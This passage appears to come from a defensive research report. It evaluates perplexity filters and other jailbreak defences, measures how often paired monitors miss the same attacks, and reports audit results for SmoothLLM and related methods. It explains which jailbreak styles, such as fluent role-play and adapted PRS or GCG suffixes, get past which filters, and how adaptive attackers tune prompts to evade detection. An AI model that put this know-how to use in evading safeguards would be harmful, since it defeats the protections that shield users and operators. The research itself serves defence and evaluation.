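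The two windowed filters used less erratic thresholds. Boreiko and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and Mura and colleagues allowed 0.5%. The higher rate lets a filter flag text that is less unusual, which probably explains part of the Mura filter's better result against AutoDAN.

The rest may come from the scoring model. A table of token pairs predicts each token from only the one before it. In "she poured the milk into the parliament", every adjacent pair of words is common, so the table gives none of them a low probability. A neural language model uses the whole sentence and gives "parliament" a very low probability. Genetic recombination can easily produce such text, in which each phrase is normal but doesn't fit what came before.

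The neural scorer in the bottom row, Llama-3-8B-RR, is a version of Llama 3 that its developers retrained so that harmful content disrupts its internal processing. This could make harmful text harder for it to predict, in which case the filter would partly measure harmfulness, and its success against AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP would overstate what perplexity alone can do. The effect can't be very strong on short text, because the same filter stopped almost none of the plain harmful requests that had worked without a jailbreak. It could still be larger on prompts that discuss the harmful subject at length. Repeating the test with ordinary Llama 3 as the scorer and nothing else changed would help settle this.

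### Translated requests

The scoring model and its tokenizer also affect how a perplexity filter scores harmful requests in other languages. Attackers translate requests because refusal training is often weaker in languages with little training data. Wang and colleagues' filter passed all 315 of their Bengali prompts, although one would expect a scoring model trained mostly on English to assign them low probability.

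Boreiko and colleagues' experiments with translation suggest why. They translated 300 harmful requests and ran them through their token-pair filter, built from an officially English dataset. The filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions, 52% of the Polish and 29% of the German, but only 1% of the Russian and none of the Korean or Chinese. It rejected 0.3% of the original English requests.

They relate these differences to how complex a language's word forms are. This doesn't explain the Russian result, since Russian word forms are about as complex as Polish ones. The writing system seems a better explanation. Like Wang and colleagues' filter, this one used a Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits text in many non-Latin scripts into single characters or parts of characters. After one such piece, only a few others are likely to follow, so the average surprise per token stays low. Finnish and Polish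 use mostly Latin letters, so the tokenizer splits their words into fragments it also uses for English, but in combinations that are rare in English.

### Which styles pass which filter

A whole-prompt filter with a lenient threshold passes essentially every style of fluent jailbreak, including role-play, the output of PAIR and TAP, and AutoDAN's recombined prompts. The claim that AutoDAN evades perplexity filters is correct for this kind of filter. Lowering the threshold would help only a little, because the filter would still average over the whole prompt.

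Windowed filters that use a simple token-pair table stop gibberish suffixes even inside long templates, but they stop only about a quarter of AutoDAN's successes and almost none of PAIR's. With a neural scorer and a stricter threshold, they can stop all of AutoDAN's successes, roughly two thirds of PAIR's and three quarters of TAP's. The result for TAP is much better than in the Gemini test, where the filter caught none of its attacks on Pro. The scoring models differed, which may explain the gap. The tasks may also explain it, since TAP's emails to Gemini had to obtain one particular action, while its jailbreaks had to obtain a harmful answer.

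Human-written role-play is the main gap in this evidence, because the tests that included it scored whole prompts rather than windows. A strict windowed filter would probably catch some of these prompts, especially long ones with invented words, unusual symbols or pasted code. It would be much less likely to catch a short role-play prompt in plain language, because such a prompt has few windows and each can be as predictable as anything honest users write.

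## Does the filter still hinder an attacker who expects it?

The attackers in most of these tests did not account for the filter. An adaptive attacker knows about it and discards any prompt it would flag. The filter may never flag a prompt from such an attacker, but it can still provide protection.

### The filter as a constraint

An attacker who expects the filter needs a prompt that defeats refusal training and also scores below the perplexity threshold. The filter therefore rules out some prompts that would otherwise work, and the attacker has to search among the rest.

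Suppose an attacker succeeds 90% of the time with unrestricted text, but only 50% of the time with text that passes the filter. The filter then prevents 40 harmful answers in every 100 attempts, even if the attacker sends only prompts that pass. An operator who counted only alarms would conclude that the filter did nothing.

A better measure of the filter's value is

protection = S(all prompts) − S(prompts that pass)

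where S is the highest attack success rate that an attacker can reach with prompts of that kind and a given budget. Nobody can observe S directly. An experiment only shows how well one particular search did, and a better search might have done better. If the search copes badly with the constraint, the experiment makes the filter look more protective than it is.

### GCG with a second objective

In 2023, Jain and colleagues modified GCG to also optimize for low perplexity. They varied the weight on this second objective from zero to one and measured success on 100 harmful requests.

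The two objectives conflicted. As the weight on low perplexity rose, the success rate quickly fell below that of requests with no suffix. At 0.1, the largest usable weight, the prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The prompts also succeeded only about as often as requests with no suffix, so the attacker gained almost nothing by getting past the plain filter.

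How reassuring this is depends on the policy model. Bare requests succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna, 31% on Guanaco and 78% on Falcon-Instruct. A return to the bare rate means that Vicuna's refusal training works again, but Falcon-Instruct refused few bare requests to begin with. Jain and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some successes may have been useless answers.

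The first result came from 20-token suffixes. Jain and colleagues then tried shorter ones with the same weight of 0.1.

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Share that passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

The ten-token suffixes did better on both measures, so the first experiment had underestimated the attacker. Longer suffixes may have done worse partly because each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, while the program can test only so many on a fixed budget. A longer suffix also fills more windows, all of which have to pass. Five-token suffixes may have done worse because too few of them work at all.

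The attacker needs a prompt that both jailbreaks the model and passes the filter, but the paper gives only the separate rates. For ten-token suffixes, the share that does both could be anything from zero to 32%. If the two outcomes were independent, it would be about 17%, compared with 5% for 20-token suffixes. The true shares may well be lower, because optimizing for one objective makes the other harder to achieve.

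Even 17% may not improve on sending the bare request, which always passes the filter because of how Jain and colleagues set the threshold. It would beat the bare request on Vicuna but not on Guanaco. The paper doesn't state which models the 52% is averaged over, so it is hard to tell how much the shorter suffix gained.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter works even against an attacker who has full knowledge of it, at least with the search programs of the time, but they expected that better programs might change this. A program that attacks an image classifier can adjust each pixel by tiny amounts in the direction that helps most, but a program that attacks a language model has to swap whole tokens. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random, and notes that human experts often find stronger attacks. If so,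 the 2023 result may be due as much to the weakness of GCG as to the strength of the filter.

### A filter made from word counts

Boreiko and colleagues repeated the test with stronger attacks and their token-pair filter. They counted the pairs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. The probability of token b after token a is then

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

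with a small correction so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter computes the perplexity of the seven pairs in each eight-token window. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because most long sequences never occur even in a trillion tokens.

The threshold is 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of real text. It allows an average surprise of about 10.6 nats per pair, or 74 nats across the window's seven pairs. If five pairs are fairly ordinary, at 6 nats each, the other two can reach 22 nats each and the window still passes. So the filter lets through a couple of very odd pairs and flags text only when several occur close together.

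This table is crude, but it suited the experiment. It gives a prompt the same score whichever policy model is under attack, so the constraint is the same for all of them. Looking up a score also takes very little compute. Boreiko and colleagues worried that a compute-heavy filter might look robust only because researchers lacked the compute to attack it properly.

They adapted five attacks to produce only prompts that pass the filter, then ran them against ten policy models with 300 harmful requests. To compare the attacks using equal amounts of compute, they counted the arithmetic operations each one used, including those of any helper models. The table shows average attack success rates. The PRS attack puts a machine-made suffix inside a readable template.

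| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter looks almost perfect against the original versions of PRS and GCG, but it lowers the success rates of the adapted versions by only seven and four percentage points, respectively.

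The adapted prompts were not fluent. On Llama-2-7B, the median perplexity of the PRS suffixes under the token-pair table fell from about 12 million to about 36,000, just below the threshold. The suffixes contained more common words than before but still made no sense. A threshold that lets through 99.9% of real text excludes only the most improbable strings, and PRS could work without them.

The filter helped some policy models much more than others. It reduced the success of adapted PRS from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B and from 95% to 80% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Starling-7B it made no difference. Perhaps the less robust models have so many working suffixes that plenty remain after the filter has removed the most improbable ones. On Vicuna-13B, for example, PRS used the same few token pairs for nearly every request, so it evidently didn't have to search very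 hard. But this can't fully explain the differences, because Gemma-7B resisted PRS better than any other model, and the filter lowered the attack's success rate there by only one point, from 46% to 45%.

### Adapted search against fluent attacks

PAIR, BEAST and AutoDAN, which were fluent from the start, lost little or no effectiveness under the perplexity filter. But they had already been much weaker than PRS without it, and they stayed weaker. Adapted GCG also beat all three on average. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that search-based attacks remain the strongest even when they must satisfy the filter, although they then need more computation than without it.

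This is good evidence that machine-made suffixes can still do harm despite a lenient filter, but weaker evidence about fluent jailbreaks in general. PAIR and AutoDAN both used Mixtral-8x7B, an old open model, to write or reword their prompts, and a better model might have produced better attacks. The comparison also left out jailbreaks written entirely by hand and attacks spread over several turns, such as X-Teaming. PRS succeeds partly because it starts from a template written by people, and the count of operations leaves out the work of writing that template.

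Later attacks have succeeded with low-perplexity prompts. For example, *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) uses reusable suffixes that take little compute to find, and *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) describes a method whose prompts nearly all passed a perplexity filter.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Boreiko and colleagues say that the low success rates in Jain and colleagues' paper created "a false sense of security". They point out that the earlier attacks did poorly even against Vicuna-7B, which had little safety training, while their own attacks succeeded against models with extensive safety training. PRS is clearly a stronger attack than the GCG of 2023, which must account for some of the difference.

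Different thresholds probably also explain some of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, while Boreiko and colleagues' main filter was designed to flag 0.1% of real text. When Boreiko and colleagues changed their threshold to flag 5% of real text, adapted PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B in a test with 50 requests. Strict filters therefore hindered the adaptive attacker in both papers. Running PRS against Jain and colleagues' exact thresholds would show how much of the disagreement remains when the thresholds match.

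A strict threshold is difficult to use, however, because blocking one in 20 ordinary messages would annoy many people. The 25% figure also doesn't measure what the best possible attack could do. Boreiko and colleagues say current attacks do poorly under strict thresholds and leave open whether better ones exist.

### Is it worth making attacks more expensive?

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to a windowed filter that scores text with Llama-2-7B. They measured how often the attack succeeded and how much compute it used on 50 requests, again with Llama-2-7B as the policy model.

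| Filter | Attack success rate | Median cost (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token-pair table | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-2-7B, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

On a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, a modest rate for data-centre hardware, these computations would take about 6, 9 and 39 minutes. The neural filter takes more computation to attack because the attacker has to run a language model to check whether a candidate prompt passes. It didn't lower the success rate any further than the table did, even though PRS had only a tenth of its usual search steps against it. Every prompt that got past this filter also passed a neural filter that scored the whole prompt.

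The two groups draw opposite conclusions from computing requirements like these. Boreiko and colleagues call the neural filter's apparent robustness "security by obscurity", since the working prompts still exist and the filter only increases the computation needed to find them. Jain and colleagues think the attacker's computing budget is the right thing to limit, so they see real value in a defence that multiplies the already large amount of computation an attack needs.

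How much the filter hinders an attacker depends largely on how often they have to repeat the search for a prompt that passes it. An extra half hour per request adds up if every harmful request needs its own suffix, but an attacker who finds one prompt that works for many requests only has to search once and can share the result. The attacker can also run the search on an open model and use the prompts elsewhere. Boreiko and colleagues took suffixes they had found on Llama-2-7B under various thresholds and tried them on larger models, including three versions of GPT. Success rates stayed high on most of these models, even for suffixes found under the stricter thresholds.

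Providers can force the attacker to find a new prompt by blocking the old one once they discover it. Boreiko and colleagues expect ready-made templates to work only briefly for this reason. But nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on it will keep working.

Evidence from commercial systems partly supports both sides. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. On the second, it took more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute credits improvements of this kind to extra layers of safeguards, including real-time monitors, but doesn't single out perplexity filters. It argues that delay gives society time to prepare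 before a dangerous capability becomes easy to misuse.

But the institute also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) adds that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. If seven hours of expert work produce a prompt that gets a model to answer 1,000 harmful questions, that is about 25 seconds of work per answer. The delay is worth much more if the provider notices the prompt after the first ten answers.

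A perplexity filter adds minutes of machine time to an attack, which is a much smaller obstacle than seven hours of an expert's attention, and that time will shrink as hardware improves. The filter therefore won't stop a determined attacker with a decent search program, but it does stop people who copy a published gibberish suffix and don't know how to adapt it. These people probably far outnumber experts.

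The filter is also a bigger obstacle if the attacker doesn't know which version is in use. The PRS suffixes adapted to the token-pair table still had a median perplexity of about 56,000 when Llama-2-7B scored them, far above the windowed neural filter's threshold of 5,000. An attacker who had prepared for the wrong filter would probably have failed most of the time. Jain and colleagues consider such secrecy realistic, since companies rarely reveal their defences in detail. The attacker could still learn about the filter by trial and error, but each failed attempt would raise an alarm and might lose the attacker an account. Someone using a short role-play prompt in plain language usually wouldn't need to prepare for the filter or probe it.

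## How can we measure whether two monitors miss different attacks?

An attacker who writes short role-play prompts can ignore the perplexity filter, so another monitor has to catch those prompts. How well the two monitors protect the policy model together depends on which attacks each one misses, and we can't tell that from their separate catch rates. If each misses 30% of attacks, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 30%.

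### Counting only the attacks that worked

The conditional catch rate is the share of attacks that a monitor flags among those that succeeded against the policy model. It excludes attacks that the policy model refused, since these do no harm whether or not a monitor flags them.

Including the refused attacks can be badly misleading. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks: 900 are clumsy and fail, and 100 are skilful and get harmful answers. A monitor that flags all the clumsy attacks and 10 of the skilful ones has an overall catch rate of 91%, but its conditional catch rate is 10%. The overall rate can also make a monitor look worse than it is, because the monitor may miss only attacks that the policy model would have refused anyway.

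To measure the conditional rate, the tester runs the policy model with every monitor switched off and keeps the prompts whose replies a judge marks as harmful. The tester then runs each monitor on those prompts, or on the replies if the monitor is designed to read replies. The result depends on how strict the judge is, and it applies only to that policy model, since a different model would give harmful replies to different prompts.

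### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of attacks that every monitor in a set fails to flag. If the tester counts only attacks that fooled the policy model, it has a simple relationship to the success rate against the whole system:

success against the whole system = attack success rate × joint miss rate

For example, if 40% of attempts fool the policy model and all the monitors miss the same 10% of those, then 4% of attempts get a harmful answer through.

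For two monitors, let A be 1 if the first monitor misses an attack and 0 if it catches it, and let B be the same for the second. The average of A is the first monitor's miss rate, a, and the average of B is the second's, b. The product AB is 1 only if both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of A and B is by definition the average of AB minus ab, which gives

joint miss rate = ab + Cov(A, B)

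If the misses are independent, the covariance is zero and the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates. A positive covariance means the monitors miss the same attacks more often than they would by chance, and a negative one means they do so less often. Dividing the covariance by √(a(1−a)b(1−b)) gives the correlation of misses, which lies between −1 and 1.

In an invented example, a tester collects 1,000 attacks that fooled the policy model, half with gibberish suffixes and half fluent. A perplexity filter catches 99% of the gibberish attacks and none of the fluent ones. A meaning-based classifier catches 60% of the gibberish attacks and 80% of the fluent ones. Within each style, the two monitors' misses are independent.

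| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 297 | 198 | 495 |
| Filter misses | 403 | 102 | 505 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The filter misses 50.5% of the attacks and the classifier misses 30%. If their misses were independent over the whole set, 15.2% of the attacks would get past both. Only 10.2% do (2 gibberish attacks and 100 fluent ones). The covariance of their misses is about −0.05 and the correlation is −0.22.

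The monitors therefore seem to catch each other's misses more often than independent monitors would. But if an attacker uses only fluent prompts, the joint miss rate is 20%, the same as the classifier's alone, so the filter adds no protection.

The negative correlation comes entirely from mixing the two styles, since misses are uncorrelated within each style. The filter does much better on gibberish than on fluent text, while the classifier does somewhat worse on gibberish, so in the pooled data each monitor is less likely to miss an attack that the other missed. Changing the mixture changes every pooled figure, even though the monitors stay the same.

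| Share of gibberish attacks | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.1% | 2.4% | −0.12 |
| 50% | 15.2% | 10.2% | −0.22 |
| 10% | 19.8% | 18.0% | −0.14 |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | undefined |

The correlation is about as strong when 2.4% of attacks get past both monitors as when 18% do, so it is a poor measure of how much protection the pair provides.

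### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Its advocates hoped that writing the programs separately would make their failures independent, so that a few moderately reliable programs could make one extremely reliable system.

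Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

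Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests. The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

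The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This second mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the program with 231 failures failed every time the other did.

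The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Extra versions still helped on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that majority-vote systems built from three of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of these systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

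### Why separate development isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

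E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value we would get if the failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative, so the failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose a developer trains two similar classifiers, and each misses 20% of fluent attacks. Half of the attacks are fairly obvious, and each classifier misses 5% of them. The other half are well disguised, and each classifier misses 35% of them. If the classifiers' misses are independent within each half, 0.25% of the obvious attacks and 12.25% of the disguised ones get past both, an average of 6.25%. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give 4%.

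The error can be much larger when failures are rare. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and nearly all failures come from a small group of hard inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. The actual rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

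E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, as with the filter and the classifier in the worked example. If the classifier instead missed 20% of gibberish attacks and 40% of fluent ones, its overall miss rate would still be 30%. But both monitors would then miss fluent attacks more often than gibberish ones, the correlation would be +0.22, and they would jointly miss 20.1% of the set instead of 10.2%.

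So theory gives some support to the hope that monitors built on different principles will fail on different attacks. But Littlewood and colleagues didn't think anyone could justify assuming negatively correlated failures in a real application, and they insisted that developers measure the dependence. They were sceptical even of systems whose parts use different physical sensors, because the programmers writing each part's software may still find the same cases difficult.

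They also show how to trace the source of the dependence. If a tester sorts the inputs into classes, the covariance splits into two parts. The first measures whether the same classes are difficult for both programs, and the second whether the programs fail together within a class. In the worked example, with attack styles as the classes, the first part is −0.05 and the second is zero. With the two similar classifiers, both parts could be positive, since disguised attacks of one kind may still vary in difficulty.

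A chatbot's developer can't reasonably average over an expected mix of attacks, because the attacker chooses the mix. Engineers can do this for emergencies at a power station, because that mix doesn't change in response to the safety system.

### Which measure of diversity to use

Many other statistics measure how differently two classifiers behave. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten of them, including the correlation of errors. Three others are easy to compute from the four counts in the worked example:

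- Disagreement is the share of attacks that exactly one monitor catches, here (403 + 198)/1,000, or 60.1%.
- Double fault is the share that both monitors get wrong. Counted over attacks only, it is the joint miss rate of 10.2%.
- Yule's Q compares the two products that also appear in the correlation, (297 × 102 − 403 × 198)/(297 × 102 + 403 × 198), which is −0.45. It always has the same sign as the correlation and is at least as far from zero.

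We can check these statistics by replacing the filter with a monitor that never fires. This monitor disagrees with the classifier on 70% of attacks, because the classifier catches 70% and the new monitor catches none. Disagreement would therefore rank this useless monitor as more diverse than the real filter. The correlation and Q are both undefined because the new monitor's output never varies. Only the joint miss rate shows that the new monitor adds nothing, since it is 30%, the same as the classifier's miss rate on its own.

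When every attack is fluent, the perplexity filter flags none of them, so its correlation with the classifier is undefined. Software that records an undefined correlation as zero would misleadingly make the two monitors look independent.

Choosing a pair by its correlation can lead to the wrong choice, even when the correlation is well defined. Suppose the developer replaces the filter with the second of the two similar classifiers. Each classifier misses 40% of gibberish attacks, independently of the other, so 16% of gibberish attacks get past both. Both also miss 6.25% of fluent attacks. Over the whole set, 11.1% of attacks get past both classifiers, and the correlation between their misses is +0.10.

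| Pair | Correlation | Joint miss rate, all attacks | Gibberish | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and classifier | −0.22 | 10.2% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Two similar classifiers | +0.10 | 11.1% | 16% | 6.25% |

The pair with the positive correlation is much better against fluent attacks and has a lower joint miss rate on the attack style it handles worst. This is possible because the joint miss rate depends on how often each monitor catches attacks as well as on how diverse the pair is. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that two good versions of a program produced by one method can be safer than a good version paired with a very different but less reliable one.

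Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments also give reason to be cautious about these statistics. With artificial classifiers of equal accuracy and roughly equal pairwise dependence, diversity correlated strongly with improvement over the best single member. With real data, the relationship mostly disappeared. They built 14,700 teams of three classifiers that used different measurements to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.47 with the team's improvement under any of the several methods they used to combine the classifiers' outputs, and most correlations were much lower. They concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value for these teams.

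Some of this weakness may come from how the teams reached decisions. Many of the experiments used majority voting, while a set of monitors often blocks a message if any one of them fires. In one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's examples, three classifiers each get 18 of 30 cases right, and their errors are slightly negatively correlated. A majority vote gets only 17 right, which is worse than any one classifier alone. But at least one classifier is right on every case, so if the cases were attacks and a single alarm were enough, the three together would catch all 30.

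Average correlation can be a poor guide for monitors, too. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that it barely predicts how much a group improves on its best member. It seems better to report the joint miss rate directly and use the correlation only to help explain it.

### Paying for the second monitor in false alarms

Adding a monitor that can block messages never raises the joint miss rate on a fixed set of attacks, because at worst it catches nothing the others missed. But it can also block harmless messages, so a fair test has to account for the extra false alarms.

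If either of two monitors can block a message, the combined false-positive rate is

f₁ + f₂ − (share of harmless messages that both flag)

Suppose the filter flags 9% of harmless messages, about the average for Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, and the classifier flags 1%. If their false alarms are independent, both flag 0.09% of harmless messages, and at least one flags about 9.9%. That combined rate would be 9% if the filter flagged everything the classifier did, and 10% if they never flagged the same message. It is therefore better for the two monitors to share false alarms, but not misses.

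Testers should measure the monitors' combined rate rather than calculate it from their separate rates. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares the two approaches for a stack of jailbreak defences. Calculating from the separate rates gave a refusal rate of 60% on harmless requests, but the stack actually refused 83%.

The worked example compared the pair, which flags 9.9% of harmless messages, with a classifier that flags only 1%. This comparison is unfair because the classifier would have caught more attacks if the developer had lowered its threshold until it also flagged 9.9%. Suppose this reduces its miss rate from 40% to 15% on gibberish and from 20% to 8% on fluent attacks.

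| System | False-positive rate | All attacks missed | Gibberish missed | Fluent missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Filter and classifier | 9.9% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Loosened classifier | 9.9% | 11.5% | 15% | 8% |

The classifier alone misses 30% of attacks on average. Adding the filter reduces this to 10.2%, but the filter's contribution is only 1.3 percentage points, because loosening the classifier achieves the rest of the reduction with the same increase in false alarms. Loosening the classifier also works much better against fluent attacks.

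Complementarity measures how much a second monitor lowers the joint miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate. For a perplexity filter added to a classifier, it is 14.6 points on gibberish and −12 points on fluent attacks. A negative value means that the developer has divided the allowed false positives badly between the two monitors. In principle, the best split can't do worse than the classifier alone, because the developer could allow the filter no false positives.

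A more lenient filter, such as Alon and Kamfonas's simple threshold, which has a false-positive rate of at most about 0.6%, could be a better choice. If their false alarms were independent, this filter and the original classifier would together flag about 1.6% of harmless prompts. Raising the classifier's own false-positive rate from 1% to 1.6% would probably improve its detection very little, so the filter would be well worth adding against gibberish attacks. Against fluent attacks, it would still add false alarms without improving detection.

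### A test protocol

A test of two monitors should start with a separate set of attacks for each style, such as gibberish suffixes, optimized but readable suffixes, prompts written by an attacking language model, and human-written role-play. Every set should use the same harmful requests. Otherwise, one style might look more dangerous only because the model was more willing to answer its requests. The tester then runs the attacks on the unguarded policy model and keeps the ones that work.

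Both monitors should process the same successful attacks. If the tester runs a new attack against each monitor, the tester can compare their misses only by request, and some requests are easier than others whatever the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that when the same attack was run twice against one undefended model, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. Two defences could therefore show a similar correlation without sharing any particular weakness.

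The tester should set the thresholds using harmless messages that resemble real traffic, including code, short replies and several languages, and then check the combined false-positive rate on harmless messages that weren't used to set them. The tester should also compare the pair with the better single monitor at the same false-positive rate. If the developer can tolerate only 1% false alarms, a result measured at a 10% false-positive rate is of little use.

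The number of attacks limits how precisely a test can estimate the joint miss rate. If both monitors miss 100 of 500 fluent attacks, the true rate is probably between about 16% and 24%. If no attack in a set of 100 gets past both, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. These calculations assume that the tests are independent, so 500 prompts built from one template may provide little more evidence than a handful.

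A fixed collection shows how the monitors handle existing attacks, so the last stage needs an adaptive attacker who knows about both monitors. The tester should count only prompts that jailbreak the policy model and pass both monitors. Separate pass rates aren't enough, as Jain and colleagues' adaptive test showed. The attacker should get the same budget against the pair as against a single monitor. A filter that looks perfect before the adaptive attack can lose most of its effect, as Boreiko and colleagues' test with PRS showed.

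The main result should be the success rate of the most effective attack style against the whole system. Suppose, in the worked example, that ordinary gibberish suffixes succeed against the policy model in 90% of attempts and fluent prompts in 50%. If the attacker searches only for suffixes that pass the filter, the success rate against the policy model is just 30%, and the classifier misses these suffixes as often as ordinary ones. For simplicity, the attacker does not try to evade the classifier.

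| Attack style | Fools the policy model | Gets past filter and classifier | Gets past loosened classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gibberish | 90% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| Gibberish adapted to the filter | 30% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Fluent | 50% | 10% | 4% |

The most successful attack style gets past the filter and classifier together 12% of the time, and past the loosened classifier alone 13.5% of the time. Adding the filter is therefore slightly better than loosening the classifier until it raises as many false alarms as the pair, even though the filter flags none of the prompts that get past the pair.

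## Do defences that work differently miss the same attacks?

Invented miss rates can illustrate a shared weakness, but they aren't evidence of whether real defences have one. Pratap and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in their August 2026 audit, which tested six defences with different mechanisms on jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Some of the six edit the prompt instead of raising an alarm, so they aren't strictly monitors. But a stack of them, like a stack of monitors, would rely on its members failing on different attacks.

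The researchers wrote down the condition each defence needs to work. Before inspecting the data, they predicted what the results would look like if fluent jailbreaks violated that condition. They gathered 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies, and three people checked a subset of its labels. The audit produced 13,800 records, including those from a separate test of attacks spread over several turns.

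Without a defence, Phi-4 answered 24 of the 100 prompts and Granite 4.1 answered 56. The other four models (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) refused all 100, so the defences could prevent harm only on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

### Four defences that edit the prompt

SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes a random 10% of the characters in each, collects the policy model's reply to every copy and goes with the majority. This defence relies on the edits breaking the attack. Edits on this scale can cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, because a suffix found by search tends to stop working when a few characters change. Typos don't change the meaning of a role-play prompt, so Pratap and colleagues predicted that SmoothLLM would do no better than the undefended model, and on average it did slightly worse.

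Erase-and-Check deletes progressively more tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the prompt is a plain harmful request followed by a suffix, one of the deletions removes exactly the suffix and leaves the plain request. For suffixes up to a chosen length, the defence's detection rate on these attacks is therefore provably at least as high as the filter's detection rate on the plain requests. This guarantee doesn't cover role-play prompts, because no deletion turns them into plain requests.

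The audit allowed deletions of up to 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt, with an average of 198 tokens removed at the 50% limit. The attack success rate was 13.2% at all three limits. Raising the limit only gives the filter more versions of the prompt to check, so the flat rate suggests that the extra versions caught no additional attacks.

Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies of the prompt, has the policy model fill in the gaps, and takes a majority vote. The model can't guess the missing tokens of a gibberish suffix, so it replaces them with ordinary text, which may stop the attack from working. The missing words of a fluent jailbreak are easy to guess from the 70% that remain, so the model is likely to restore the jailbreak.

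Semantic Smoothing also votes over seven versions of the prompt, but it produces them by paraphrasing, summarising, translating or otherwise rewriting it. This works only if the attack depends on the prompt's wording rather than its meaning, and a faithful paraphrase of a persona prompt still sets up the persona.

The table shows the attack success rates for the single-turn prompts, including the perplexity filter.

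| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four models | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.7% |
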